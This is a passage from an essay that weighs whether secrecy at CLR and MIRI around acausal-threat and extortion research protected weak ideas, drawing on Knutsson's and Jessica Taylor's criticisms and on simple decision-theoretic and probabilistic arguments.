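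The subject probably put people off too. Many AI safety researchers care mainly about preventing human extinction, and some of them, like the donor who compared charities, disagree with CLR's ethics. Others may accept the ethics but see no way to make progress. A commenter on the 2026 agenda had looked into safe Pareto improvements but prioritized other research because they found no good enough way to advance them. The commenter asked for a list of concrete situations in which safe Pareto improvements should help, and DiGiovanni agreed that working through such situations was important. CLR benefits from requests like this, and the commenter could make it only because the agenda was public. But the exchange also shows that an outsider may understand the work and still decide to do something else.

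These explanations can reinforce one another. A small group has little time to edit a sensitive document until it is safe to release, so it is more likely to leave it unpublished. Fewer public documents attract fewer researchers, and the group stays small. CLR's reviews don't contain enough information to show how much each factor contributed. CLR could learn more by releasing some old drafts that it now considers harmless and seeing whether outside readers find errors that its chosen readers missed.

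## The charge that secrecy protected weak ideas

If CLR released its old drafts and outsiders quickly found serious errors, that would support the natural suspicion that secrecy protects weak ideas. The suspicion rests on a four-step argument.

1. Ideas improve when people who want to prove them wrong examine them.
2. Such people can't examine an idea that a group withholds as hazardous, and those who have heard of it may feel that they shouldn't discuss it.
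3. The group's reasons for thinking the idea hazardous usually depend on its content, so outsiders can't check those reasons either.
4. A group that is wrong about the hazard may therefore never find out.

The charge applies especially to acausal threats. A biologist can be sure that a pathogen is deadly and still have good reason to keep the method for making it secret. An acausal threat is mostly an argument, and if the argument is unsound, most of the danger disappears. A critic who found the flaw would show both that the idea was weak and that there was little reason to hide it. Some danger might remain, because a threatener who believed the bad argument could still act on it.

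The word "hazard" makes the problem worse, because calling an argument an information hazard implies that it is at least partly right. People who can't read the argument may take this on trust. *Infohazards vs Fork Hazards*, a forum discussion, looks for a separate name for ideas that would be hazardous if true but are probably false. One suggestion, "conditional infohazard", would suit many arguments for acausal threats better, since it leaves open whether they work.

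People who suspect that secrecy protected weak ideas may mean that a group kept its research secret to escape criticism, or that secrecy kept weak ideas alive, whatever the group intended. Or they may mean only that outsiders can't tell whether the ideas are weak, which could be true even if the group had honest motives and excellent ideas.

Simon Knutsson and Jessica Taylor, who both have inside experience, have published relevant criticisms, but neither makes the charge about CLR's work on acausal threats. It is unclear whether anyone else has done so publicly. Kat Woods's doubts about closed circles concerned s-risk research in general.

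### Knutsson and the communication guidelines

By October 2019, Knutsson was a doctoral student in philosophy and a former researcher at the Foundational Research Institute (later renamed CLR). That month, Knutsson (2019) criticised the Effective Altruism Foundation's communication guidelines and Beckstead's companion document, neither of which was public yet. The foundation's guidelines discouraged pessimism about the future and asked writers who did defend pessimistic views to "go beyond academic norms" in presenting the best arguments against those views.

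Beckstead had argued in his dissertation that the future is astronomically valuable in expectation if humanity may survive for a very long time. The foundation's guidelines suggested citing the dissertation. Beckstead was also one of two investigators for the $1 million grant that Open Philanthropy awarded the foundation in July 2019. That month, Stefan Torges, one of the foundation's directors, showed Knutsson both documents. Knutsson gathered from a conversation with a manager there that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without the guidelines. He suspected that they served partly to suppress ethical views that competed with Beckstead's.

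Knutsson had a personal stake in this. A journal had accepted his paper *The World Destruction Argument*, which challenges moral views on which it could be right to kill everyone and replace them with happier beings. Torges asked whether he had considered changing its title or abstract. Knutsson refused, and Torges did not pursue it. Another manager said that if a forum question quoting the paper had been framed around "world destruction", he might have discouraged the person from posting it. Knutsson was also told, in effect, that he could probably get funding if he followed the guidelines.

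He has good evidence that the two sides had coordinated what they would say, because he quotes a message from Torges. Torges wrote that the foundation would promote pessimism about the future, and s-risks, "to a lesser extent". In return, he expected more widely read texts to take its perspective into account, and said that it had already commented on a forthcoming book by the philosopher Toby Ord. This suggests a motive other than escaping criticism, namely reaching a larger audience.

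The evidence about the grant is weaker. In a separate account, Knutsson (2019) says he asked Torges whether Open Philanthropy had made the money conditional on what the foundation would say. Torges replied that he couldn't share further information, and later that the foundation wasn't interested in discussing the matter with him. Open Philanthropy told Knutsson that it had nothing to add to its public page about the grant. The foundation and Open Philanthropy may have been hiding a condition, keeping an ordinary confidence or avoiding an argument with a hostile critic.

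The guidelines are some evidence against Knutsson's suspicion. Beckstead wrote that it would be counterproductive if they led anyone to cite work that didn't deserve it, or to treat ideas as more plausible than they seemed. But such a rule applies only to what people write, so it doesn't help a reader who never sees a pessimistic argument because its author decided to write about something else.

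Once the foundation published the guidelines, anyone could check what it was asking for. But Knutsson thought that the version he first saw in July was more strongly worded, and the foundation would not show it to him again.

If Knutsson is right, the foundation helped protect other people's optimistic views about the future by asking its own side to argue less loudly. That is a serious criticism of CLR's parent organisation, but it has little to do with whether CLR hid weak research of its own, and nothing to do with acausal threats.

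### Jessica Taylor on secrecy at MIRI

Jessica Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. (Mia Taylor, who later helped lead CLR, is a different person.) She described MIRI's secrecy in two posts, *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021) and *Occupational Infohazards* (Taylor, 2021).

In the second post, Taylor writes that MIRI's leaders were considering mathematical models of agents who commit themselves in advance and extort one another, a generalisation of throwing away the steering wheel in Chicken. According to her, MIRI kept some of this mathematics secret because it expected harmful consequences, which it mostly did not specify. MIRI's 2018 announcement of its secrecy policy did not give this reason, so her account is more direct evidence that it withheld work on extortion. She does not say whether the models involved acausal threats.

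Taylor's main argument is close to the one at the start of this section. Taylor argues that MIRI asked a lot of its staff and donors because of what it said it might achieve, but withheld the information they needed to judge those claims. MIRI said this information was dangerous, but also withheld what they needed to judge whether that was true.

Taylor's chief example concerns human-level AI. Nate Soares, then her boss, told her that the pieces needed to build it were probably already available and that someone only had to put them together. He said it would be dangerous to explain how, but encouraged her to work it out herself. Taylor, who had a master's degree from Stanford and had studied machine learning there, thought this was a ridiculous thing to expect. Because Soares kept the details secret, she was unsure whether he had a design at all, even though she worked for him. She later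 concluded that he had no workable one. He replied that he hadn't meant to call the idea highly probable and hadn't expected either of them to produce a design that worked.

Taylor also pointed out that people can test secret knowledge. In the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, mathematicians used secret methods to win public contests. She complained that Soares and others did not use their apparent knowledge to win bets or arguments. A commenter replied that an organisation that feared the consequences of building such an AI would be unlikely to advertise that it knew how. That is a good answer about AI designs, but a group with secret mathematics about extortion could use it to solve a harmless open problem in bargaining theory. That would show that the group was skilled, though not that it was right about the danger.

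MIRI had said that secrecy would let its researchers share ideas with colleagues more freely, but Taylor recalls that leaders told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, since someone on a secret project would have to admit it. She says they were told to talk to an executive instead, who could connect people with similar projects. If this is accurate, secrecy kept some ideas from critics inside the organisation as well. Taylor left before MIRI announced its policy, though, and its practice may have changed.

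Other people disputed parts of her account. She wrote both posts partly to explain a psychotic breakdown she had in 2017, and she believes the secrecy contributed to it. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander disagreed with her about its causes. In the comments collected under *Experimental Two-Axis Voting* (2021), Soares called many of her claims "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted", though he responded only to passages that mentioned him. One commenter listed over twenty passages where he thought she had presented inferences as facts or drawn misleading comparisons. The claim about extortion was not on his list, but he said he had stopped only because it was taking up too much of his evening. Nobody in these exchanges seems to have confirmed or denied the extortion claim.

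Taylor doubted that MIRI's private research was as good as its earlier public work, but conceded that she might be exaggerating the change because she had become disillusioned. A statement by MIRI that she quotes is better evidence. In 2020, MIRI reported limited progress on the research it had begun in 2017, which its leaders had previously been most excited about, and said they were looking for more promising approaches.

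MIRI's secret programme disappointed the people who had started it. Hostile critics might have spotted the problem sooner and saved MIRI some of the three years it spent on the programme. But MIRI's leaders did notice the problem, so the programme did not continue indefinitely. Research on a hard problem can also fail even when the ideas behind it are sound. MIRI did not describe the programme as research on threats, so its failure is weak evidence about the quality of the extortion mathematics.

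### Checking a claim that nobody may discuss

Someone who asks whether an idea is hazardous may get no answer. In *Commentless downvoting is not a good way to fight infohazards*, a LessWrong post, a hobbyist describes asking the forum whether a project on causal reasoning in language models might be dangerous to publish. Some readers downvoted the question without explaining why. The hobbyist couldn't tell whether they thought the project was dangerous or just disliked the post, and argued that anyone who claims to judge hazards owes authors an explanation, because authors will otherwise stop asking and publish elsewhere.

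A commenter pointed out that the question was only a few hours old and had a positive score. The hobbyist may have mistaken silence for disapproval, which is easy to do. A newcomer who hears only that acausal threats are a sensitive subject is in a similar position. She doesn't learn which arguments worry people or whether someone refuted them years ago.

Self-censorship can also damage reasoning about related subjects. Someone who avoids discussing a worrying argument about threats may not explain a result in bargaining theory that refutes it, because the explanation would mention the argument. Others may then keep believing the argument or waste time rediscovering the refutation.

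Decision theory gives outsiders some reason to be suspicious when a group withholds information for their own good. A rational person who is choosing only for herself can't expect to do worse by being told a fact, since she could ignore it. A group that withholds the fact to protect her must think that she would reason badly about it, or that someone else would treat her differently because she knew it. Acausal threats are supposed to work in the second way, so the group may be right. But she can't tell this apart from a case where the group simply benefits from her ignorance.

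The hobbyist proposed that AI safety researchers offer to assess projects in private and give their reasons, or at least publish guidelines that authors can apply themselves. Either would help people who already have an idea, but not an outsider who doubts a group's assessment of an idea she has never seen.

Such an outsider could publish a general objection instead. For example, Yudkowsky's point that nobody today knows enough about a superintelligence to become its target applies to many possible threats without describing any of them. A group withholding an argument could then say yes or no to whether the objection defeats it, which would reveal very little. Outsiders would still have to trust the answer, but it would be definite enough for an independent reader with access to the document to check.

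### The case for secrecy

The main reason to withhold research is that publication is hard to undo. Suppose a document has a 5% chance of being dangerous. Publishing it would do 100 units of harm if it is dangerous, and 1 unit of good in each of the next ten years if it is harmless. Publishing now is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 on average. If the group could wait a year and learn for certain whether the document was dangerous, it would publish only in the harmless case, and waiting would be worth 0.95 × 9 = 8.55 on average.

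But if the group learns nothing during the year and then publishes anyway, it gets only 0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 100 = 3.55. With these numbers, waiting is worthwhile only if the year has at least a 19% chance of settling the question. The defence therefore depends on someone continuing to examine the idea. To show that waiting had worked, a group would need examples of documents that it held back, learned more about, and then released, edited or kept private for a better reason than before. CLR does not seem to have published such examples.

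Defenders can also say that a group can still get criticism of a hidden idea by showing it to trusted readers. If each reader has an independent 2% chance of noticing a fatal flaw, at least one of ten private readers will find it about 18% of the time, compared with about 98% for 200 members of the public. But ten specialists who each have an independent 20% chance will find it about 89% of the time, so a few good readers can do nearly as well as a crowd. If the specialists all share the assumption that hides the flaw, however, adding more readers of the same kind hardly helps.

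A group could show that its private criticism works and still keep dangerous details secret. It could report how many drafts it sent to outsiders, how many of those readers disagreed with the main conclusion, and how many projects it dropped or changed as a result. CLR does not seem to have published such figures, or an example of private criticism that led it to reject an idea.

The hardest defence of secrecy to answer is that proving a hazard harmless may require spreading it. To show that an argument for a threat fails, a critic normally has to state it, and if the refutation contains a mistake, readers are left with the threat. General objections avoid this problem only for the arguments they clearly cover, which may not include those a group is most anxious to withhold.

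It is also hard to say what would show that this caution was right. If a group stays silent and nobody makes an acausal threat, the silence may have prevented one, or there may never have been any danger. Publication would not be a clear test either, because the feared harm might come from an AI system that doesn't exist yet, or happen where nobody on Earth could observe it. The best available evidence would come from independent readers, including some initial sceptics, who examined the withheld argument and agreed that it was sound and dangerous. No such review seems to have taken place publicly, but a group could arrange one privately and announce the result without revealing the argument.

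### How well each version of the charge holds up

No public evidence shows that CLR kept its acausal research secret to escape criticism. CLR told donors that secrecy made its progress hard to review, and it published Soares's doubts about its work in its own fundraiser. A group that wanted to avoid scrutiny would have had little reason to do either, though admitting a limitation does little harm when donors can already see it. Knutsson has stronger evidence of deliberate influence over what people said, but it concerns pessimism about the future. Taylor warned readers not to blame Soares personally for what she considered features of the situation at MIRI.

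The claim that secrecy protected weak ideas is more plausible, because it doesn't require bad motives. To establish it, a critic would need to find a withheld idea that turned out to have flaws outsiders would have noticed. CLR's best-documented case, surrogate goals, is mild evidence against the claim, since most of one outside critic's objections had already appeared in the proposers' own writing. But this is only one case, and CLR may have published the ideas it was most confident in.

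Outsiders can't tell how good the withheld work is, but the secrecy is only weak evidence that it is bad. Suppose that half of research groups do weak work, and that 80% of weak groups withhold most of their research, compared with 60% of strong groups. Learning that a group withholds most of its research then raises the probability that its work is weak from 50% to only 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or about 57%. If weak and strong groups are equally secretive, the probability doesn't change.

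Old drafts would be much more informative, provided CLR did not choose which ones to release. Suppose a trusted outsider drew ten harmless ones at random and gave them to critics. If 30% of the drafts had serious flaws that the critics could recognise, the chance of all ten passing would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. A clean result would be good evidence about CLR's standards in general, but weaker evidence about the documents CLR still considers dangerous, because fewer people have probably read those.
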